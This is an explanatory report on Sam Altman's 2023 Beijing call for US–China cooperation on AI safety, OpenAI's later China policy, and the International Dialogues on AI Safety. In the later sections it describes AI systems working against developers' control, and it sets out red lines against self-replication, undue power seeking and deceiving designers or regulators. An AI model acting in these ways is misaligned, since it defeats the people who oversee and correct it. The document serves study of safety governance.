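# Sam Altman's June 2023 call in Beijing for US–China cooperation on AI safety, and what followed

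## What Altman said in Beijing in June 2023

On 10 June 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke by video link to a conference in Beijing and asked Chinese researchers to help make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe. OpenAI is the American company behind ChatGPT, the chatbot whose release the previous November had set off a worldwide boom in AI. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute with state backing, hosted the conference. At the time, the US government treated China as a rival and was trying to slow its progress in AI.

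### Background

Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), the fullest press account of the speech, reports that Altman was in the middle of a tour of more than 20 countries on five continents. He used the tour to ask for regulation. Saudi Gazette's *OpenAI CEO calls for global cooperation to regulate AI* (2023) reports that in Seoul, the day before the speech, he wanted governments to coordinate their rules for generative AI, which produces text and images. But in London at the end of May, he had said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it passed a law making companies responsible for how people use their systems.

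That same month he and hundreds of others had signed a one-sentence statement that called "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published it. *AGI Safety*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, lists among the signatories Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who ran two of OpenAI's main competitors.

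BAAI is a non-profit with support from China's Ministry of Science and Technology and from Beijing's city government, according to The Star's *OpenAI’s CEO calls on China to help shape AI safety guidelines*, a reprint of Bloomberg's report on the speech. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, had named it as one of three front-runners in AI innovation. In Global Times' *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023), a report from a Communist Party newspaper, it appears as "a private non-profit organization", with no word of its state sponsors. Those sponsors were in the room: a vice minister of science and a deputy mayor of Beijing both spoke at the opening, as China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023) notes. BAAI's yearly conference was also one of the main places where Chinese and Western researchers met. ETCentric's *Altman Calls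 on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking*, a digest of the American coverage, mentions speakers from Nvidia and Anthropic on one side and from Huawei and iFLYTEK, two Chinese firms under US sanctions, on the other. (The US government put BAAI itself on a trade blacklist in 2025.)

The sanctions were part of a wider policy. In October 2022 the United States had introduced export controls on China, which forbid companies to sell it certain goods without a government licence. The controls cover the advanced chips that developers use to train and run large AI models, and the machines needed to make them. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, so a country that cannot buy them has to design its own, settle for weaker ones or find ways to do more with fewer. The Wall Street Journal, as summarised by ETCentric, put China one to two years behind the United States in generative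 AI at the time of the conference.

### The argument of the speech

On the second day, Altman opened a forum on AI safety and alignment. Longport's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023), a preview for Chinese investors, billed the talk as his first to a Chinese audience and announced live streams on Weibo and WeChat, two of China's largest social platforms. The auditorium in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, was full.

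Altman told the audience that most public attention had gone to the faults of existing AI. He considered these serious but was confident that developers would fix them, and he wanted to talk about what would come next. The newspaper Global Times, in *OpenAI CEO calls for global cooperation on AI regulation* (2023), reported his forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, might surpass human experts "in nearly every domain" within a decade and might eventually produce more than some of the largest companies. He said the resulting wealth could raise living standards for everyone. "We must manage the risk together in order to get there," he added. He had used nearly the same sentence, without the word "together", in a blog post that Fortune (2023) quoted in May.

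The technical part of the talk concerned alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Developers train a large model on enormous amounts of text and then adjust it, in part by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer, rather than writing its goals into it directly. The model may learn to do what the raters want, or it may learn to produce whatever they will approve. The difference shows only when an answer is wrong in a way the rater fails to notice, which can happen more often with more capable systems. Altman cited GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as a sign that alignment research helps, since it had brought the model's answers closer to human values. For stronger systems he suggested scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems.

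Altman then appealed to China, saying that a problem this hard needs "the best minds from around the world" and that China has "some of the best AI talent in the world". He granted that great powers have their differences, but said they had found ways to cooperate on important matters even in the worst of times. He also quoted the Chinese proverb about a journey of a thousand miles.

Two other speakers at the conference disagreed on points that mattered to Altman's argument, namely how soon powerful AI would arrive and how hard it would be to control. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the audience that the field was "nowhere near reaching human-level intelligence" and that developers could keep future systems under control by designing their objectives well. If LeCun was right, there was no hurry. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI who had recently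 left Google, gave the closing talk. He now thought that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might arrive much sooner than he used to believe, and he knew of no case in which something much less intelligent controlled something more intelligent.

Altman's point about talent, even if its premises are true, is not enough to support cooperation between the two countries. Able researchers in China can work on alignment at home and publish their findings, and everyone benefits without any agreement between Beijing and Washington. A separate reason for states to cooperate is that precautions in one country do little good if developers in another build a dangerous system without them. Altman's governance proposals depend on this reason, though in the press accounts he relies on it more than he argues for it.

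### Two proposals and a first step

According to Synced, Altman proposed that countries agree on international norms and standards for AGI through an inclusive process, so that the same guidelines apply everywhere. He also proposed that they cooperate on verifiable ways to build trust that developers of increasingly powerful systems are working safely.

"Inclusive" was a pointed word to use in Beijing. American and European officials had met in Sweden at the end of May to discuss voluntary codes of conduct for AI, and Altman was describing a process in which China would help write the rules. Verification is more demanding, because an outsider must be able to check whether a company or state is keeping its promises. In practice, that requires some view of how developers train and test their models, which companies and governments guard closely. None of the longer accounts mentions Altman proposing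 a method, though he did say, "I have no illusions that this will be easy."

As a smaller first step, he suggested that the international scientific community could set up ways to share technical advances in AGI safety while respecting intellectual property, which would not require governments to sign anything. But the condition about intellectual property left each company free to decide what to withhold. Safety findings can be hard to separate from trade secrets, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better product.

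The day before, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science, said from the same stage that he hoped all parties would "strengthen international cooperation and open sharing", in the translation that accompanies CSIS's *Wu Zhaohui, Member of the Party Group and Vice Minister*. Wu expected new forms of machine intelligence to be increasingly disruptive as well as valuable, which gave him some common ground with Altman. But while Altman asked for sharing in safety research, Wu asked for it in AI generally, which had obvious appeal for a government under chip controls.

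What Altman left out matters as much as what he said for judging later events. Synced, Global Times and Bloomberg do not report any request for a treaty, a limit on AI development or a change to the chip controls. Their summaries are weaker evidence than a complete transcript would be, though reporters would have had every reason to print a call to lift American sanctions. The first two omissions are more striking because in May Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had called for an international authority over superintelligence and floated a yearly limit on how fast AI capabilities could grow. Inquirer's *OpenAI CEO Asks China For AI Rule Making* (2023) sets those ideas beside the Beijing speech. Global Times mentions that Altman liked to cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, as a precedent, but does not make clear whether he did so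 in Beijing.

In its account of Altman's proposals, Synced prints "API governance" and "API safety" where he was plainly talking about AGI. An API is the interface through which other companies' software connects to a model, so worldwide norms for "API usage" would amount to rules for OpenAI's customers. MLex's *OpenAI CEO calls for China contribution in global cooperation on AI regulation* (2023) uses "AGI safety" and "AGI governance", and Synced uses the right term in one direct quotation.

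Global Times printed the passage on trust twice. Its 10 June report put the phrase "in a verifiable way" at the start of the wrong sentence. Its 11 June report replaced both the phrase and the admission of difficulty with an ellipsis. That may be ordinary trimming, but anyone who read only the second version would not have learned that Altman had raised verification.

### The exchange with Zhang Hongjiang

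After the speech, Altman took questions from Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's chair. In a discussion translated by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, Zhang called AGI the field's current goal and warned Chinese companies not to assume they would catch up as they had with the mobile internet.

Synced places the remark about Chinese talent at the end of the questions and garbles it. In its version, China has some of the best AI "systems" in the world, and the rest of the sentence makes no sense. Bloomberg and Global Times both have "talent", followed by the point about how difficult alignment is. The Wall Street Journal recorded how the answer ended: "So I really hope Chinese AI researchers will make great contributions here." The correction changes the meaning, because Altman was praising people and inviting them to work on alignment. Some of the warmth was surely courtesy, since he was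 answering a Chinese host in front of a Chinese audience.

He also wanted many countries involved because developers need much more input than they have to understand what users prefer in very different societies. Understanding those preferences is a separate problem from getting a system to follow anyone's intentions at all, and researchers outside China cannot easily take the place of those inside it in this work.

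Bloomberg wrote that OpenAI "planned" to open-source more of its models as part of its work on safety, while Global Times wrote only that the company was discussing it. Both reported that Altman named no model or date. Open-sourcing mattered in practice to his listeners, who could not officially use ChatGPT but could run any model whose trained parameters were free to download. BAAI had just released its Wu Dao 3.0 models this way. OpenAI next published open-weight language models, as these downloadable models are called, in August 2025. Altman also said that GPT-5 would come at some point but "not anytime soon", and that he hoped OpenAI would one day return to robotics.

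### How the press reported it

Bloomberg's report shaped the coverage that followed. Zheng, in *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety*, began by attributing to Altman the view that China should play a key role in shaping the "guardrails" for powerful new AI systems. No quotation in the report matches that sentence. The nearest is the one about talent and alignment, which concerns research rather than a say in the rules. Altman had also asked for international norms through an inclusive process, which would give China a say, but the lead merged these two parts of what he said. Caixin's *OpenAI’s CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023) carried the merged version in China the same day. Two days later, in the headline of Li, in *OpenAI CEO*, a piece for a Chinese trade site, the key role had become a "vital" one.

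Other outlets emphasized different points. The Wall Street Journal's reporting, as later articles quote it, focused on talent and the hope for Chinese contributions, which is close to what Altman said. Asia Business Daily's *'ChatGPT' Altman*, a Korean report, cites the Journal but describes his remarks as a call for the two countries to cooperate on regulation. A news report that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted said he asked for more collaboration on AI "development", which would be a far larger request that the quotations do not support. Trivium China's *The better AI angels of our nature* (2023), a briefing for people who follow Chinese policy, used the vaguer, safer wording that the two countries should find common ground.

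Zhang told Wired (Knight, 2023) that AI researchers in China were also deeply concerned about the new capabilities, and that Altman was "doing humankind a service" with his tour. Several Chinese scientists, including BAAI's director, had signed an open letter that spring calling for a pause in the development of more powerful systems. Zhang said that BAAI had long concentrated on more immediate risks but would now "definitely have more efforts working on AI alignment". He also said that "smarter models can actually make things safer." If so, safety depends partly on greater capability, which makes it harder to separate an exchange of safety research from the competition that the chip controls were meant to influence.

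Global Times reported a more guarded view from Wang Peng, a research fellow at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences who attended the conference. Wang agreed that regulation was urgent but thought global rules would be hard to reach while some in the United States were playing up a Chinese threat. Wang expected cooperation in certain areas at most, and placed the responsibility on countries that build "high walls", an allusion to American technology restrictions.

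American critics pointed to OpenAI's own restrictions on Chinese users. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Top American AI Exec Praises China While His Company Reportedly Throttles Access* noted that OpenAI blocked users in mainland China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria, and had recently cut off Hong Kong without giving a reason. CNBC reported that Google was also restricting its chatbot in Hong Kong, and linked both decisions to fears about China's influence on the territory's open internet. The charge of hypocrisy is weaker for the mainland than for Hong Kong. Bloomberg explained that Chinese data and censorship rules had long kept out Western services, so OpenAI could hardly have operated there legally. In any case, scientists can still exchange papers when a company withholds a product from consumers.

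The Daily Caller News Foundation also noted that, less than four weeks before the speech, Altman had told Congress that a "peril" of regulation was that it might "slow down American industry" so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". After presenting China to Congress as a competitor that could pull ahead, he presented it in Beijing as a source of talent for a common problem. The two statements are compatible, since nothing Altman is reported to have asked for in Beijing would have slowed an American company down.

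## What Altman and OpenAI said and did about China afterwards

In Beijing, Altman had not said which country should lead the effort he was asking for. Eleven months later, in Washington, he did.

### 2024: taking sides

On 7 May 2024, Altman took questions from two foreign-policy scholars at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. One asked how the government's focus on chips as a strategic priority affected OpenAI. Altman replied that the company was "very much clearly on the side of the US and our allies", according to the transcript, *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI* (Brookings, 2024). But he also raised a "humanitarian angle", saying that AI should benefit everyone, including people who live under governments that OpenAI disagrees with. He said the company argued all the time about how to balance the two and had no answer. When pressed for examples of the trade-offs,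 he named where to build data centres and where to refuse access to OpenAI's services.

Altman wanted the United States to lead a coalition, open to many other countries, that would build the infrastructure for AI and have "rules of the club" for the most catastrophic harms. He expected to disagree with China's government about many important things, but he thought both sides wanted to reduce catastrophic risk and should "try really hard" to agree on "some of the highest level safety issues". This proposal was narrower than the norms for AGI he had proposed in Beijing, and he hedged it by calling himself the non-expert in the room. It is still better evidence of his position than his earlier praise of Chinese talent, because foreign-policy specialists in Washington had little reason to reward him for being friendly to China.

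Three weeks later he spoke by video to a UN conference in Geneva. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), he guessed that China would have its own large language model, different from the rest of the world's. He also thought the UN should start working out how to collect humanity's preferences about how AI behaves, a task he had wanted Chinese help with in 2023. When the interviewer asked whether companies should match every dollar they spend on capability with one on safety, Altman said that much of the work on a model like GPT-4 fits neither label. If so, companies would struggle to take the first step he had suggested in Beijing, which was to share their safety advances while keeping the rest to themselves.

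In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that from 9 July it would block connections to its API from countries where it did not offer its services. OpenAI was starting to enforce an existing rule, but many Chinese start-ups had built products on its models by going through foreign servers, and Chinese AI companies hurried to offer them replacements. The block also made safety testing harder, since outside researchers test closed models largely through the API.

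On 25 July Altman published an article in the Washington Post, written for American readers in an election year. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*, calls it the fullest statement of a stark choice between the United States and its allies building AI and spreading its benefits, and authoritarian governments using it to entrench and extend their power. Altman also wrote that setting global norms for AI would require the United States to "engage with China" and keep up a dialogue. This was one sentence in an article about winning, but it means the article doesn't prove that he had dropped the idea of cooperation.

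### 2025: DeepSeek and the White House

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model at what appeared to be a much lower cost. Altman wrote on X that R1 was "impressive" and that having a new competitor was invigorating. OpenAI told the Financial Times it had evidence that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A few days later Altman told Reddit users that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" in keeping its models closed.

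OpenAI took a much harder line on China when it addressed the US government. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, which had asked for ideas on AI policy, the company called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", compared it to the telecoms company Huawei, and warned that the Communist Party could force it to manipulate its models. OpenAI wanted the United States and its closest allies to ban Chinese models that put privacy or security at risk. It also asked for relief from state-level AI laws and for the freedom to train on copyrighted work, arguing in both cases that China would otherwise pull ahead. Because OpenAI wanted these policies, it had a strong incentive to describe a Chinese rival in terms that would alarm the government, so the submission is weak evidence of what it thought about working with Chinese scientists.

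Altman made a similar case to the Senate that May. He said it would be "disastrous" to make companies get government approval before releasing a model, and that the American lead over China was not large. Two years earlier he had suggested to senators that a new agency license the most powerful models.

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight language models under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. People in China could download them too, so Altman's Beijing audience eventually got the open models he had talked about. But he presented them to Americans as a way for the world to build on technology made in the United States and based on democratic values. He told reporters that without such a release the world would mostly have built on Chinese open models, and that this was a factor in the decision. He also doubted that export controls on chips were working.

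In two documents dated ten days apart that autumn, OpenAI's message depended heavily on its audience. In October, OpenAI (2025) told the White House science office that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 while the United States had added 51, and that a shortage of electricity threatened America's advantage in AI. In November, *AI progress and recommendations* (OpenAI, 2025), a post for the general public, urged the leading laboratories to share safety research and find ways to ease the race between them. This resembled the exchange Altman had proposed in Beijing, but it involved companies instead of the international scientific community.

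### Early 2026: complaints and a seat for China

In February 2026 OpenAI complained about distillation to the House of Representatives' committee on China, alleging that people linked to DeepSeek had disguised where their traffic came from to get round OpenAI's access block. The same month Altman told an interviewer that the progress of Chinese technology companies was "remarkable". Neither statement rules out cooperation on safety, but the complaint made sharing technical work harder to defend in Washington, where it could look like helping companies already accused of taking American technology.

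Three months later, on 13 May, a reporter asked Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, about the summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, which was hours away. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that the company would support a global AI governance body led by the United States with China as a member. Lehane said AI "transcends" the usual trade disputes, and he thought America should use its lead to build such a body. The fuller text in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) compares the body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Altman often cited in 2023 and to which China belongs.

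In June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, OpenAI argued for an international body that could slow AI development. In July, Altman returned to emphasizing American leadership, proposing a "US-led international forum" in the Financial Times. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes his idea of making AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Access to American technology would be the reward for joining. This wording would in principle allow China to take part, though OpenAI's own services remained closed there.

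Two weeks after that article, Lehane (2026) wrote of "a democratic vision for AI" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* and described American state laws as the groundwork for a global framework. *Keeping America out in front on AI*, a post in OpenAI's policy newsletter, describes a still narrower group of countries. In it, the company wants national safety institutes to share evaluations among "democracies and like-minded nations". Altman was not the most hawkish American AI executive, however. Stan notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls.

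### September 2026

The proposals became much more specific in September, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into websites. On 8 September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The next day, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for compatible international standards, including on when development "should slow or stop". He wrote that the United States would need credible standards at home before it could lead abroad, and asked Congress to make safety requirements mandatory.

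In an interview with Fortune on 11 September, Altman said that Trump and Xi Jinping would deserve the Nobel Peace Prize if they could agree on something that "should be easy to agree to" (Ma, 2026). He described an agreement that could fit on one page and would set rules for testing, monitoring and alignment that each side would have to meet "before anyone proceeds". Both countries, or an international body, would oversee compliance. Altman thought that a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors, would probably not be enough.

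The page would have to deal with two fears. One is that developers in either country lose control of a system they have built, which common standards address directly. The other is that one country reaches superintelligence first and can then dominate the other. This second fear is why neither can safely slow down alone, and why Altman wanted oversight to catch a country "running away" as well as one that breaks the rules. Each government would have to believe that the other was not secretly training a more powerful system. *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman told Vanity Fair the same day that the two countries could agree on standards with a way to check compliance. Neither account gives a method for checking it, so verification is as unsolved in this version as it was in the Beijing speech.

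If the United States is ahead, it would also give up more than China under a rule that nobody proceeds until everyone meets the standard. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that America was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way.

OpenAI published its detailed plan, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, on 21 September, as the two governments prepared for a second summit. It has sections on linking national and international standards and on common measurements and incident reports, and its last heading is "The United States should lead". According to Curi (2026), in *OpenAI proposes AI standards after U.S., China talks*, safety institutes around the world would help set standards through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American institute. They would share a way of classifying incidents and of tracking and reporting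 alignment problems, both in tests and after release. American and Chinese officials had just discussed warning each other of dangerous incidents, which would require some agreement on what counts as one.

The next day Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, was "cautiously optimistic" about the United States working with China and called communication a "starting place" (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*).

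Altman addressed the UN Security Council, where China has a permanent seat, on 23 September. He said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). According to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), he asked for international standards, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for governments and companies to tell each other about safety incidents. He also said OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. ABC noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week since they called for a slower pace.

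Altman attended the White House dinner for Xi later that week but told Vanity Fair he was not in the room for the substantive talks. In a second interview, on 2 October, he said the self-regulation accord that Trump had signed with American AI executives was "much better than nothing" but that more would be needed. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also wrote that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, so he still saw the competition he had wanted the two presidents to restrain as part of the problem.

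### Beijing and September compared

| | Beijing, June 2023 | Fortune interview, September 2026 | Standards paper and UN address, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | Many countries, through an inclusive process | The United States and China | Safety institutes, working through the American one |
| What others can verify | That developers are working safely | That each side meets standards for testing, monitoring and alignment | Incidents, if developers report them honestly |
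| China's role | A source of talent and a participant in setting norms | An equal party that oversees and accepts oversight | Unspecified in the press accounts |
| Slowing down | Absent from the press accounts | Nobody proceeds before meeting the standards | OpenAI promises to slow down when necessary |

The two September proposals differ from each other about as much as either differs from the Beijing speech. The proposal in the Fortune interview treats China as America's equal, with a right to oversee American developers, while the one in the standards paper would run the work through an office of the US Commerce Department. The two could coexist, with a short bilateral agreement on the gravest risks inside a wider system of American-led standards, but China would then have to accept measurements that its main rival had done the most to design. A Gizmodo article, *OpenAI Calls for US to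 Lead Global AI Standards* (2026), asked whether Beijing would be happy to trust the United States with that. Altman did not face this question in 2023 because he had used the word "inclusive".

The September proposals also resemble the May 2023 blog post, which discussed restraint through an international authority and a possible limit on the growth of capabilities. In Beijing the next month, Altman asked mainly for research and trust. Three years later he returned to restraint and, in the Fortune interview, addressed the proposal to China by name.

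### Why the message changed

Statements made in public show a position and only indirectly a motive, but the record fits some explanations better than others.

Commercial and political interest explains Altman and OpenAI's actions in 2025 well. Each time OpenAI warned the White House or Congress about China, it was also seeking something for itself, such as lighter regulation, copyright exemptions or more electricity. The distillation complaint protected its products, and even the Financial Times proposal would have created a group of approved customers. Their actions in September 2026 are harder to explain this way. OpenAI was now asking Congress for mandatory rules, and Altman was calling for international standards a day after Trump had said that the United States "rejects" global regulation of AI. Altman softened the disagreement by talking about American leadership and a Nobel Prize,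 but an executive interested only in pleasing the White House would have had no reason to bring the matter to the UN. Commercial interest could still have played a part, because an agreement with China would also slow OpenAI's Chinese competitors, and companies need the government's help to coordinate without breaking antitrust law.

The rise of Chinese AI explains some of the same statements. DeepSeek's success came shortly before OpenAI's harsh submission of March 2025, and Altman said that Chinese open models had influenced the August release. China's progress is also a reason to negotiate, since American precautions achieve less once Chinese developers can build comparable systems. In his September article, Lehane expected models from around the world to approach the current frontier. But the Brookings interview, the access block and the Washington Post article all came months before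 DeepSeek released R1, which weakens this explanation.

People who think OpenAI has been consistent can say that it has supported both American leadership and talks with China. Altman argued for both at Brookings in 2024 and in the Washington Post that July, and Lehane did so in May 2026. The Fortune interview fits the part about talks. The March 2025 submission doesn't contradict this position, but it supports only the part about leadership. However, the position is so broad that almost anything the company might say would fit it, from a ban on Chinese models to a treaty. It also leaves out a real change for the Chinese side. In Beijing, Altman invited Chinese researchers into a common project without mentioning who would be in charge, and a listener who took that at face value could fairly feel that the terms had changed by the following May.

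The reason Altman gave, the state of his own company's technology, accounts for the September timing better than any of these explanations. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, quotes him as doubting that OpenAI could "push much further on capabilities" without better ways to monitor and align its models. He had an interest in sounding responsible that week. But by early October he was also saying that OpenAI had paused a training run for this reason, and the company had held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Both steps would cost OpenAI more than an interview, which makes it less likely that he was only trying to sound responsible.

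## Talks between Chinese and Western scientists

In Beijing, Altman suggested that scientists start by sharing safety research. Four months later, in October 2023, senior Chinese and Western researchers met in England for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The talks are unofficial, so participants cannot commit their governments to anything. The organisers do not credit Altman with the idea, but the dialogues brought together the kind of people he had in mind.

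### Who takes part

Four scientists convened the first meeting. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The others were Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. FAR.AI organised the event with a Berkeley research centre and the Ditchley Foundation, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit that began as a FAR.AI project, now runs the series. It takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to the dialogues' website, IDAIS.

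Some of the Chinese participants are close to their government. Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua, advises China's cabinet. The Western participants have weaker ties to Washington. Of the 24 people who signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, 13 were based in China, but only about five worked for American organisations and none for the US government. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), mentions a separate unofficial dialogue between Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, which is more strictly US–Chinese.

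BAAI took part early on. Zhang Hongjiang, who had questioned Altman in 2023, signed the first three statements. He is not the Zhang who convened the dialogues. BAAI also co-hosted the second meeting, according to *AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI. BAAI's chairman and director also signed that meeting's statement.

Later that month Zhang joined a public panel in Beijing, translated in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024). He said that any AI model should in future have to pass a safety certification before release, and that open models were easier to check. He had just signed a statement calling for at least a third of AI research spending to go to safety. On the panel, he said he had heard that the share for nuclear plant equipment was 95%, and suggested 10% or 15% for AI, "because this technology may also lead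 to human extinction".

There is no record that OpenAI took part. The published lists of signatories for the first four meetings include nobody from the company. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), an account of the fifth, names only the best-known participants, none of them from OpenAI. OpenAI staff could have attended without signing. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, so working for a leading American developer did not prevent someone from signing. An OpenAI co-founder did sign a different document, the Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025, according to The Verge's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm*. So did Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*.

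### What the scientists asked for

| Date | Place | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| 10–11 March 2024 | Beijing | Red lines that no AI system should cross |
| 5–8 September 2024 | Venice | Treatment of AI safety as a "global public good", with emergency agreements between states |
| 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | Safety assurances from developers and red lines that others can verify |
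| 17–19 April 2026 | London | Commitments by states to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

In Venice the scientists also asked for more funding for research into how to check safety claims made by developers or states. Their request implies that nobody yet had a reliable method for the verification Altman had called for.

At the Shanghai meeting, the scientists wrote that some existing models had already shown both the ability and a tendency to work against their developers' control. They had previously written about the danger as mainly a future one, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) noted the change of tone.

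The London meeting turned to a different danger, the misuse of AI. The signatories predicted that within a year people with very few resources would be able to mount some cyberattacks that only states could manage before. They wanted developers to test models before release and to delay wider access if the results warranted it, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate this. Rival governments can probably agree more easily to keep such tools from terrorists than to slow their own developers, so the request may be more practical than the earlier ones. It is also further from alignment, the problem Altman had wanted Chinese help with, and the London statement mentions loss of control mostly as a later risk.

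Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the statement in English and Chinese, and the two versions differ slightly. In the English version, states should "commit to prevention efforts", while in the Chinese they should commit to working together on prevention. The stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in the English version, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. These differences do little harm because the statement is not binding, but the first would matter a good deal in an agreement between governments.

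### The Beijing red lines

The Beijing statement is the most specific of the five about what AI systems must not do. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories proposed these limits, and said they would add to them:

- No AI system should be capable of copying or upgrading itself unless people have explicitly approved the step and help to carry it out. The limit covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
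- No AI system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No AI system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it can or will cross any of the other lines.

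The limits on self-improvement, cyberattacks and deception apply to what a system can do, which is stricter than limiting what it does. A developer would break the cyberattack limit by building a model capable of such an attack, even if the model never carried one out. Limiting capabilities lets testers check for violations before release. The deception limit helps enforce the others, because a system that can deceive its testers can pass a test it should fail.

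Power seeking is the hardest of the five to test for, because an AI agent that asks for more computing time to finish a job gains a little power, and the word "unduly" does not specify how much is too much. The self-improvement line requires human assistance as well as approval, so a company could not authorise its models to build their successors without human help.

The signatories also described how to enforce the lines. Governments would register models and training runs above a certain size or capability, and an international audit would check each country's rules. Countries would have to meet the common standard to access global markets, an incentive much like the one Altman attached to his American-led forum in July 2026. The burden of proof would fall on developers, who would have to show that their systems would not cross a line. These proposals went well beyond what Altman reportedly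 asked for in Beijing nine months earlier.

### Joint research

Joint technical work, which was closer to what Altman had suggested, is harder to find than joint statements. The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* (2025) reports that more than 100 experts from eleven countries met in Singapore in April 2025 and agreed on priorities for technical safety research. China was also among the countries that nominated experts for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review that Bengio chairs. The priorities and the review help researchers decide what to work on, but neither is an experiment that American and Chinese teams ran together.

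Chinese scientists have also done a good deal of safety research. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI over the previous six months. The count does not show how much of this research was done jointly with Western scientists.

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks, with a technical report on tests of 18 leading models for warning signs. The dangers they covered included self-replication, deception and cyberattacks, so developers can use their work to test models against several of the Beijing red lines.

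### Whether the talks changed anything

Supporters of unofficial talks argue that they prepare ideas and contacts for officials to use later. The Beijing statement points to the Cold War, when scientists and governments worked together to help avert nuclear war. There are signs that the scientists' ideas have spread. The World Economic Forum (2025) cited the Beijing statement when it proposed red lines. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* records that the scientists called for incident reporting and contingency plans in Venice. Two years later, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up an incident channel. In Venice the scientists also encouraged states to support AI safety institutes. Five months after Venice, China launched what it describes as its counterpart to those institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

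In Beijing, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials. The organisers say the officials were enthusiastic. Around the time of the Shanghai meeting, Geoffrey Hinton met a vice minister of science and the city's party secretary, who sits on the Politburo. The official summaries do not specify which risks they discussed.

The most direct testimony is from Ya-Qin Zhang, who said in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* that many governments, "including China", had used the statements in forming their policies. However, he helped found the dialogues and did not name a specific policy.

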